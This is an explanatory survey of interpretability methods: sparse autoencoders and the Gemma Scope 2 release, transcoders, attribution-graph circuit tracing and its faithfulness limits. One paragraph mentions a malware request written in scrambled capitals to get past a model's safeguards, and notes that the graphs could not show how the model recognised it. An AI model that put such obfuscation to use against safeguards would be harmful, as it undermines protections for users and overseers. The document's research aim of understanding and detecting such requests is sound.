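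None of this shows whether people can understand the latents, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters judge one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 judgements in total. The SAEs covered JumpReLU, TopK and Gated types at three layers, three places and three levels of L0. Raters saw text on which the latent fired at strengths from weak to strong, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. The three types got similar ratings, so JumpReLU's better reconstructions did not seem to make its latents harder to understand. However, a small difference could easily go undetected with only 135 judgements per type.

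An automated version of the test used many more latents. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's value on every token. JumpReLU latents again did about as well as the others. But Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, which makes the task easier. An SAE with random weights also scored above zero on average, though much lower than the trained SAEs.

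Google DeepMind also tested whether SAEs trained on a base model, which only continues text, work on the chat version made from it. On 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs from the base model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was wider. One explanation is that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

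However, the comparison was weaker than it looked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, later pointed out that the chat SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary documents formatted as chat turns, not on real conversations. The base SAEs did nearly as well as chat SAEs that had missed most of what is specific to chat.

### Splitting and absorption

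A wider SAE reconstructs activations better at the same L0, but even in 2024 Google DeepMind doubted that the widest available SAE was always the best choice, because wide SAEs tend to break general concepts into pieces. In feature splitting, for example, a narrow SAE has one latent for punctuation, while a wider one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

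In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in a tiny model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead. A researcher who used the general latent to find female words would miss "Lily", and looking at the latent's strongest examples would not reveal the gap.

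The L0 penalty causes this. If the "female word" and "Lily" latents both fire on the name "Lily", the penalty is 2λ. If the direction of the "Lily" latent already contains the "female word" direction, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ. Training therefore tends to drop the general latent wherever a specific one can replace it, and a wider SAE has more specific latents. For the same reason, training produces latents for combinations, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

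Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the error term. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

error = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses the smallest group of latents, x̂₂ a larger group that includes the first, and x̂ₖ all of them. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the groups contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The smallest group has little room for a latent as narrow as "Lily". If "female word" is in that group and stays off when the name appears, the smallest group's reconstruction becomes less accurate, even though the full one doesn't.

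Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words. They trained a probe on the raw activations to find where Gemma represents, for example, "starts with E". Then they counted how often the SAE's latents for that letter stayed off on a word beginning with E while a latent for that specific word fired. With an L0 of 40, the rate was 0.49 for an ordinary SAE (a variant of TopK) and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE also spread each letter over an average of three latents, compared with one for the Matryoshka SAE. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

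Google DeepMind used a version of this method for Gemma Scope 2 and says in the release post that the method resolves certain flaws found in Gemma Scope. That is plausible, but the technical paper reports no absorption rate for the released SAEs and lists whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting as an open problem. The 0.05 figure comes from different SAEs on an older model and covers only first letters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same useful latents.

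The effect of the ordering is visible in Gemma Scope 2's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, where latents with low index numbers fire much more often than later ones, as one would expect if the early latents are the general ones.

### How many latents fire, and how often

In the 2024 release, a researcher chose λ and found out only after training what L0 it produced. For the study with human raters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to pick the SAEs that happened to come closest to 20, 75 and 150. For Gemma Scope 2, the team set a target L* and replaced the linear penalty with a quadratic one:

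penalty = λ × (2/L*) × (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, the penalty is zero when 50 latents fire, 4λ when 60 do and 100λ when 100 do. At 100 latents, twice the target, it equals the old linear penalty. Google DeepMind says the factor 2/L* makes the gradients of the two penalties roughly match at that point, but by this formula the quadratic penalty's gradient is four times as large there. The gradients match at 1.25 times the target. This possible error doesn't affect anyone who uses the SAEs.

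A second change deals with latents that fire too often. The first Gemma Scope had a small cluster of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and such latents tend to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in the SAEs of *Jumping Ahead*. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, 0.06% is 79 latents. If each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, together they would supply eight or more of the active latents on an average token, which is a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

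The L0 penalty does nothing to prevent them. Smith and colleagues point out that L0 is just the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as fifty that fire on 1% each. They tried adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If p is a latent's frequency and p₀ a chosen scale, the charge is proportional to

p + p²/p₀

With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is now 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the latent that fires half the time and 0.55 in total for the fifty rare ones. In the experiments, this removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstructions only slightly worse.

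Gemma Scope 2 combines the quadratic L0 penalty with a penalty of this kind, and Google DeepMind reports that an aggressive setting eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This may not be an improvement. Smith and colleagues warned that training might split a frequent, obscure latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure. They also thought some frequent latents might represent something real that nobody understood yet.

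### Training on real conversations

Smith and colleagues compared two ways of improving the chat SAEs, either by training new ones from scratch on conversations or by training finished SAEs a little further on conversations. Both improved results on a test of detecting harmful requests, and neither was clearly better. They recommended further training of finished SAEs because it takes less compute.

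Google DeepMind followed that advice in Gemma Scope 2. It took user prompts from two chat collections, LMSYS and OASST1, had the chat versions of Gemma 3 answer them, and continued training the base SAEs on the results. Every SAE for a base model has a chat counterpart. Because the counterpart starts from the base SAE's weights, a researcher can compare the two to look for what chat training changed.

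The team also fine-tuned a few SAEs with an extra loss term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. Squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, including parts that hardly affect the output. The extra term makes training favour latents that matter to the model's answers.

### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

The new release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. In 2024 only the 2B and 9B models had SAEs on every layer. The larger models matter because some behaviour appears only at scale, and the chat versions because jailbreaks and refusals occur in conversation. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes two sets of SAEs for each model:

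| | Every layer | Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same three |
| Number of latents | About 16,000 or 262,000 | About 16,000, 65,000 or 262,000; a million on the residual stream only |
| Target L0 | 10 or 100 | 10, 50 or 150 |

The width of 262,144 appears as 256k in some of the documents and 262k in others. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total, so the every-layer set alone comes to 188 × 3 × 4 = 2,256 SAEs, or twice that with the chat versions.

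The release also includes transcoders for every layer and two kinds of multi-layer model. A crosscoder learns one set of latents for four layers together, because a feature that persists through the model would otherwise appear as a separate latent at each layer. Cross-layer transcoders, which approximate all the MLPs at once, exist only for the 270M and 1B models. To train these larger networks with less compute, the team initialized them with latents from the finished single-layer SAEs, skipping any that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

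Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over one trillion parameters. The parameter count is plausible. An activation of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has 2 × 262,144 × 5,376 weights, or about 2.8 billion. For both the base and chat versions of the model, the every-layer set includes two SAEs of this size on the residual stream of each of the 62 layers. Those 248 SAEs alone have about 700 billion weights in total.

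By the time of the release, the team had stopped most of its fundamental research on SAEs, after the SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. It published the new set hoping that others would find it useful.

### How well the new SAEs work

The technical paper mostly repeats the earlier tests on the new models. SAEs with more latents or a higher L0 again reconstruct activations better, and SAEs on the residual stream again increase loss the most. Transcoders do better when they include a direct linear connection from input to output, because they then don't need latents for the simple part of what an MLP does.

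This time a language model replaced the human raters. It saw passages where a latent fired and passages where it didn't, wrote an explanation, and then used the explanation to predict which passages in a mixed list made the latent fire. In the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, frequently firing latents scored slightly lower than rarely firing ones, while width and L0 made no significant difference. The hand check in *SAEVerbalizer*, on an SAE for the 27B model, found usable latents mostly at low index numbers, where Matryoshka training tends to put the latents that fire most, which suggests a different pattern for frequency. The two studies used different models and standards, so each result could be correct for its own case.

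Averaging interpretability scores over latents can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which a few thousand meaningless latents do all the reconstruction and the other hundred thousand each respond to one particular pair of words. Nearly every latent would score well, so the average would be high. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. With this weighting, most types of SAE became less interpretable as L0 rose, which is a reason for caution about the finding that L0 makes no difference.

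The reconstruction scores can make an SAE look more accurate than it is. In many language models, a few numbers in the activations are enormous on certain tokens, so a large part of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and get a low FVU while doing much worse on everything else. In an outside check, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) calculated the FVU of several public releases with and without the dominant direction. For the first Gemma Scope, the two figures were within about 5% of each other. For Gemma Scope 2, the typical FVU outside the dominant direction was 2.1 times the overall one. At that ratio, an SAE with an overall FVU of 10% would miss about 21% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which carries most of the content. Comparing the two releases by overall FVU therefore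 overrates the newer one.

Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs from different random starting points to see whether the latents with the largest effect on a model's predictions would reappear. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not reappear, but most did in Gemma 2 (87% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model). They did not repeat this experiment on Gemma 3, where the dominant direction may matter more. Others could do so using Gemma Scope 2, which includes extra SAEs that differ only in their random seed, for one combination of width and L0 in the four-layer set.

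### Choosing an SAE

Google DeepMind recommends a residual-stream SAE with 262,000 latents and a medium L0, between 30 and 60, for steering or for finding latents connected with some behaviour. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the chat models, suggests 65,000 latents as an equally good choice. Medium-L0 SAEs exist only at the four selected depths, so a researcher who wants to follow a concept through every layer has to choose between a target L0 of 10, which leaves out more of the activation, and one of 100, which gives many more latents to read on each token.

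The recommended tools for attribution graphs are the transcoders on all layers, in the version with the direct linear connection. The smaller width of 16,000 may be more practical, because the resources needed to compute a graph grow quickly with the number of latents, especially in the larger models. The file names give L0 only as "small", "medium" or "big", and the threshold for "big" differs slightly between documents. Each SAE's configuration file lists the exact L0 target.

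## Circuit tracing with attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which latents are active at one point in a model, but not what activated them or what they do next. Circuit tracing is meant to show both for a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly active latents and whose edges measure how much each node contributed to later ones and to the predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the method and applied it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small 18-layer research model.

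### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing. Much of a latent's effect on later layers passes through the MLPs in between, and an MLP's nonlinear function makes the effect of one input depend on all the others. A transcoder gets around this by taking the MLP's place. It reads the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

These are the formulas of an SAE, except that training makes ŷ match MLP(x) instead of x. Each latent has an input direction (its row of W_enc) and an output direction (its column of W_dec). Researchers call this type a per-layer transcoder because there is usually one for each layer.

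A skip transcoder adds a direct linear connection from input to output, with no sparsity penalty on it:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstruction for layer 3, for example, uses latents from layers 1, 2 and 3:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

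Here a₁ is the list of latent values at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the matrix through which those latents write to layer 3. The layers have to train together on the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. Anthropic's penalty for a latent with value a is λ tanh(c‖d‖a), where ‖d‖ is the combined length of its output directions and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows once a latent is strongly active, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents, as with an L0 penalty.

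Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. Models often repeat information across layers, which keeps it from fading as the residual stream grows. With per-layer transcoders, each repetition is a separate node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to latents in layer 1.

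### How one edge is calculated

Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, the only nonlinear steps left between latents are the attention pattern and normalisation. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each token takes from earlier ones. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Circuit tracing runs the model once on the prompt, records the attention weights and divisors, and treats them as constants. The path from one latent's output to the next latent's input then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the contributions to that input add up.

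For two latents on the same token, the contribution along the residual stream is

edge = a × (d · e)

where a is the source's value, d its output direction and e the target's input direction. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses this simple form for models of cell biology. If the latents are on different tokens, an attention head has to carry the signal. The head multiplies d by a fixed matrix M and by its attention weight α, so the edge is a × α × (Md · e). The full edge adds up all such routes, and for a cross-layer transcoder it also adds up the layers to which the source writes.

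Suppose a residual stream has only three numbers and normalisation divides by 1. A "say Austin" latent on the last token of a prompt has the input direction (0, 0.6, 1). On the earlier token "Dallas", a "Texas" latent has the value 4 and the output direction (0.5, 1, 0). One head has an attention weight of 0.5 on "Dallas", and its matrix copies the second number into third place and drops the rest, which turns (0.5, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1). The dot product of this result and the input direction of "say Austin" is 1, so the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. The table adds some other inputs.

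| Source | Calculation | Edge | Share of total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent on "Dallas" | 4 × 0.5 × 1 | 2.0 | 43% |
| "Capital" latent on the last token | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 | 39% |
| The last token's own starting vector | given | 0.5 | 11% |
| Error | given | −0.3 | 7% |

The edges sum to 4.0, which is the score of the target latent, "say Austin", before its threshold is applied. If a researcher sets "Texas" to zero, the score falls to 2.0, which is still above the threshold of 1, so the latent stays on. If the researcher flips "Texas" to −4, the score falls to 0 and the latent switches off.

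The error row is necessary because transcoders are imperfect. At every layer and token, the method subtracts the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output and adds the difference back as a constant, so the reconstructed model's output exactly matches the original's on this prompt. In the graph, each difference is an error node, which sends edges to later nodes but receives none, so nobody can trace where the error came from.

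A program can calculate all of a target's incoming edges together. A single backward pass from the target, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the target's sensitivity to every earlier point in the model. The program then multiplies those sensitivities by the sources' values and output directions to get the edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this with earlier methods, which either used a lot of computation to switch off latents one by one or estimated the effects less accurately.

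### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find the nodes that matter most to the output. The program takes the absolute size of each edge and divides it by the total coming into the target, as in the table's last column. It then multiplies these shares along each path. If "say Austin" supplied 60% of the input to the output token "Austin", then "Texas" would have an influence of 0.6 × 0.43, or about 26%, through that path. With A as the matrix of all the shares, the total over paths of every length is

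B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. In one example, where the model completes the acronym of an invented security group, this leaves 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a looser threshold.

People then read each latent's strongest examples and group latents with the same role into a "supernode", mostly by hand. In another acronym prompt, three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters there. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents automatically and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce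 this work. Grouping by hand leaves a lot to judgement, so two people could group the same graph differently and explain it differently.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the model, so researchers test it by changing some latents in the real model and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. With cross-layer transcoders, adding a latent's direction at every layer it writes to can double-count its effect, because the change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next. To avoid this, Anthropic usually calculates the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, holds them fixed, and lets the model run normally after that range.

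Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look, because when attention is frozen, the effect on the next latent in a chain follows almost automatically from how the edge was calculated. The tests are informative mainly because they show whether the change also affects later latents and the output.

### The May 2025 release

The library Anthropic released in May 2025 can run these tests as well as draw graphs. Anthropic included some graphs that nobody had analysed yet and invited others to study them. Neuronpedia also displays the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's papers.

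By mid-June, Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin. Researchers can also upload graphs they made with other code. Goodfire contributed one for GPT-2, and EleutherAI contributed one for a small four-layer model.

The library runs on modest hardware. Transcoders are often much larger in total than the model they are used to explain, so the library keeps their output matrices on disk and loads them only when needed. Gemma 2 2B fits on the free GPUs of Google Colab, an online notebook service. Hanna and colleagues traced models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest in earlier open-source work had 2 billion.

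### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example tests whether a model reasons in two steps. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma 2 2B answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might just associate Dallas with Austin.

The saved graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has a Texas supernode made up of six latents on the token "Dallas", in layers from 4 to 20. Five latents on "capital" form a second supernode, and two on "state" form a third. At the last token, four latents form a supernode for naming a capital city. One of these is the layer-21 latent that received the label "cities" under Decode's newer labelling prompt.

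To test the Texas group, Hanna and colleagues traced a second prompt about Oakland and found a matching group for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values, holding the changes through layers 16 to 21. They report the probabilities for a slightly reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

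| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not in the top five |

This shows that the latents affect which capital the model names. It is weaker evidence for the two-step route, because California latents at ten times their strength might promote "Sacramento" directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge they often need such exaggerated changes, and suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

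Tests on Neuronpedia that only suppress latents are more informative here. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that suppressing the Texas group makes the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing the capital group makes it answer "Texas". The model therefore seems to represent the state and the request for a capital separately. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" but not proof.

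In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a post by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph contains shortcut paths from Dallas straight to Austin as well as the two-step route. So Gemma appears to both reason through Texas and rely on a direct association.

Hanna and colleagues also examined a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). The graph has separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their values and let the model keep writing, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The topic stayed the same but the language changed, as expected if the model handles them separately. Both cases reproduce findings Anthropic had already made on its own models. The paper gives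 no general measure of how faithful the Gemma graphs are.

### How faithful the graphs are

Anthropic's measurements on its own models are more systematic. The simplest test replaces every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder, without adding back the transcoder's errors, and checks whether the most likely next token stays the same. In the 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents, the token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

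Two other scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter. It follows influence all the way back from the output and counts only the share that reaches the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the 18-layer model:

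| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |

The cross-layer version seems to get a higher replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter, which leaves fewer steps at which influence can be lost. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 0.60 (0.8^2.3) remains after 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 0.40 remains after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the reported scores.

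A transcoder can give the right output by a different method from the model's, so none of these scores shows that the model computes its answer in the way the graph describes. To check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in the real model and measured the effect on later ones. Over 20 prompts, the influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The graph is therefore a good guide to which connections matter, at least over the few layers in which they made the change.

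Another experiment compared the effects of making the same change to the real model and to its reconstruction. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

Cross-layer transcoders may also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model works that way, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

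### Replications and disagreements

The five-organisation post reports tests of whether the method works outside Anthropic. EleutherAI wrote its own library, and Goodfire built an internal version. Lindsey and colleagues say the replications reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. The open models were small, so their behaviours were often less interesting than Claude's.

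Goodfire tested GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be greater than 11. Earlier work had described how GPT-2 completes such prompts. Goodfire found relevant latents in its cross-layer transcoder without special tuning, including one that fires only when the starting year ends in a number near 11 and then promotes larger numbers. Other latents promote large numbers regardless of the year, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

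This description of the mechanism is more fragmented than the earlier one. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* presents the result as a validation, but also as a hint that sparse models may break up a mechanism differently. The narrow latents could reflect real structure in the model, or they could exist because the sparsity penalty favors a latent that covers one case exactly.

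Four teams also compared eleven types of transcoder. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. The best way to get a graph of a given size was to train transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as desired and then prune.

Skip transcoders reconstructed activations better but did not get clearly better replacement scores on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear connection passes along errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a net advantage, so it is still unclear whether they are better overall.

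In a separate experiment, the teams fine-tuned a skip transcoder so that the model's predictions would change less when transcoders replaced all its MLPs. The divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. So matching the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily make the graph more complete.

Anthropic had found that transcoders came out significantly worse unless it shuffled the training tokens, but the post reports that skipping the shuffling made training less stable and hardly affected the final result. This matters to small groups because shuffling involves storing activations, and a billion tokens' activations from every layer of a 1B Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes.

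### Latents that match single neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), who had both co-written the post, questioned whether many transcoder latents reflect the model at all. Mateusz Piotrowski had also co-written the circuit-tracer library. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they studied 13 public per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these made up 6% to 37% of latents, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of activations.

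In one experiment, pairs of transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B differed only in their random starting point. In a transcoder with a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of those corresponded to neurons. The unmatched latents depended largely on the random starting point, so a graph made with a retrained transcoder could have different nodes for the same prompt.

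A third test compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Using only the latents that match neurons gave the same score, and using only the other latents gave about 0.05.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders as graph units. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. After they trained a single linear correction on the output of the most active neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. Gemma Scope's transcoders still had higher replacement scores at the usual levels of sparsity.

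Transcoder latents were also much better than neurons at picking out rare, specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for latents and neurons that matched 1,500 two-word phrases. They found a latent that fired most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, but almost never found such a neuron. In a graph for translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner "red" latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model itself uses such concepts.

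This suggests that people reading a graph can be more confident in latents from late layers that match neurons than in latents from early layers, where matches are rare. The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary, but in two public ones, the latents that relied most on cross-layer connections resembled neurons least. This may mean that those connections don't correspond to anything the model does.

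### What attention and errors hide

Because the method treats attention weights as constants, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head attended to that token because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows that the model copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it recognised that option as right.

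An attention weight comes from multiplying one token's query by another's key, so explaining it means looking at pairs of latents, one from each token. If each token has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 pairs for every head.

To include attention in these graphs, OpenMOSS uses Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with a larger set of simpler units, of which only a few are active at a time. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the repeated-name mechanism in a two-layer model, but the model was too weak to show much else. OpenMOSS later extended the approach to Qwen3 1.7B, and Neuronpedia has offered these graphs since April 2026. According to Lin and colleagues, each attention unit appears as a triangle, and selecting one lists the latents, and pairs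 of latents, that made it attend to a particular token. Their examples include a Dallas graph with attention nodes.

Errors can hide just as much of a model's computation. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. Transcoders probably do worst on text this unusual, which is a serious weakness for anyone studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

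Better transcoders should reduce the error. One approach is TopK, which circuit-tracer has supported for per-layer transcoders since April 2026. In cross-layer transcoders, keeping a fixed number of latents per layer wastes some of them, because middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) sets one limit for the whole model instead. The paper's transcoder for Qwen3 8B uses 360 latents per token across 36 layers. It learned to use about 14 on layer 16 and, on average, fewer than one on the last layer.

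On average, it left 27.1% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% when each layer had the same number of latents, so sharing the budget helped only slightly. A JumpReLU version did worse, at 32.2%, and 41% of its latents had stopped firing. This seems to conflict with the five-organisation post, in which JumpReLU did best for cross-layer transcoders, but that post used the tanh penalty, while Zhuo and colleagues used the same quadratic penalty as Gemma Scope 2. They found that this penalty weakens near the target number of active latents, which left their model with 452 instead of 360. They report that their method also gives more complete graphs, and they have published the weights.

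### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph records one calculation. It can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. For this sum, Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Some latents act like entries in a lookup table, firing for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

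Other researchers studied many sums together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate latents, because they are trained to reconstruct accurately, not to preserve geometry. Lookup entries might then describe each sum correctly without showing the general method.

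The fixed part of an edge, d · e, doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can use it to look beyond a single prompt. But many latents that are never active together still have large values of d · e, and these connections have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together, or by studying only the latents that are active on addition problems. The weighting can miss cases where one latent matters because it keeps another inactive.

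A single graph contains only active latents, so it omits inactive ones that may help explain the model's answer. Anthropic found that Claude has "can't answer" latents that are on by default and suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that such a latent is missing from the graph. Comparing the graph with one for a prompt about an invented "Michael Batkin" shows the latent active in the second graph but not the first. The five-organisation post lists merging graphs as future work and has not led to a general tool for it, but Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs can search any graph in Neuronpedia's format for small recurring patterns of connections.

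### Larger models

Cross-layer transcoders quickly become large and slow to train, because each latent needs a separate output direction for every later layer. A two-million-latent transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has roughly 65 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training it on a billion tokens would take 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU. For a five-million-latent transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, trained on three billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours.

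Because Zhuo and colleagues fix the number of active latents in advance, their program can skip the inactive ones when it calculates outputs, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train than cross-layer ones, and users can avoid training altogether by using ready-made sets. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists per-layer sets for every size of Gemma 3 up to 27B, and a cross-layer set for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model.

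The library originally relied on TransformerLens, which supports only models that someone has rewritten for it, so unfamiliar model designs were another barrier. The nnsight option removes that restriction and is required for Gemma 3, but it is slower and uses more memory, a drawback for the large models that need it most. Long prompts add to the problem because the number of active latents grows with every token. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens, far fewer than such a model typically generates when reasoning through a problem.

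Many of the largest open models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many separate MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many latents as there are neurons. They say this in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which have so many neurons that the transcoder would have to be enormous.

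## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it, without using latents. To read an attribution graph, by contrast, a researcher has to work out what dozens of latents stand for, usually from labels and example texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

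### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

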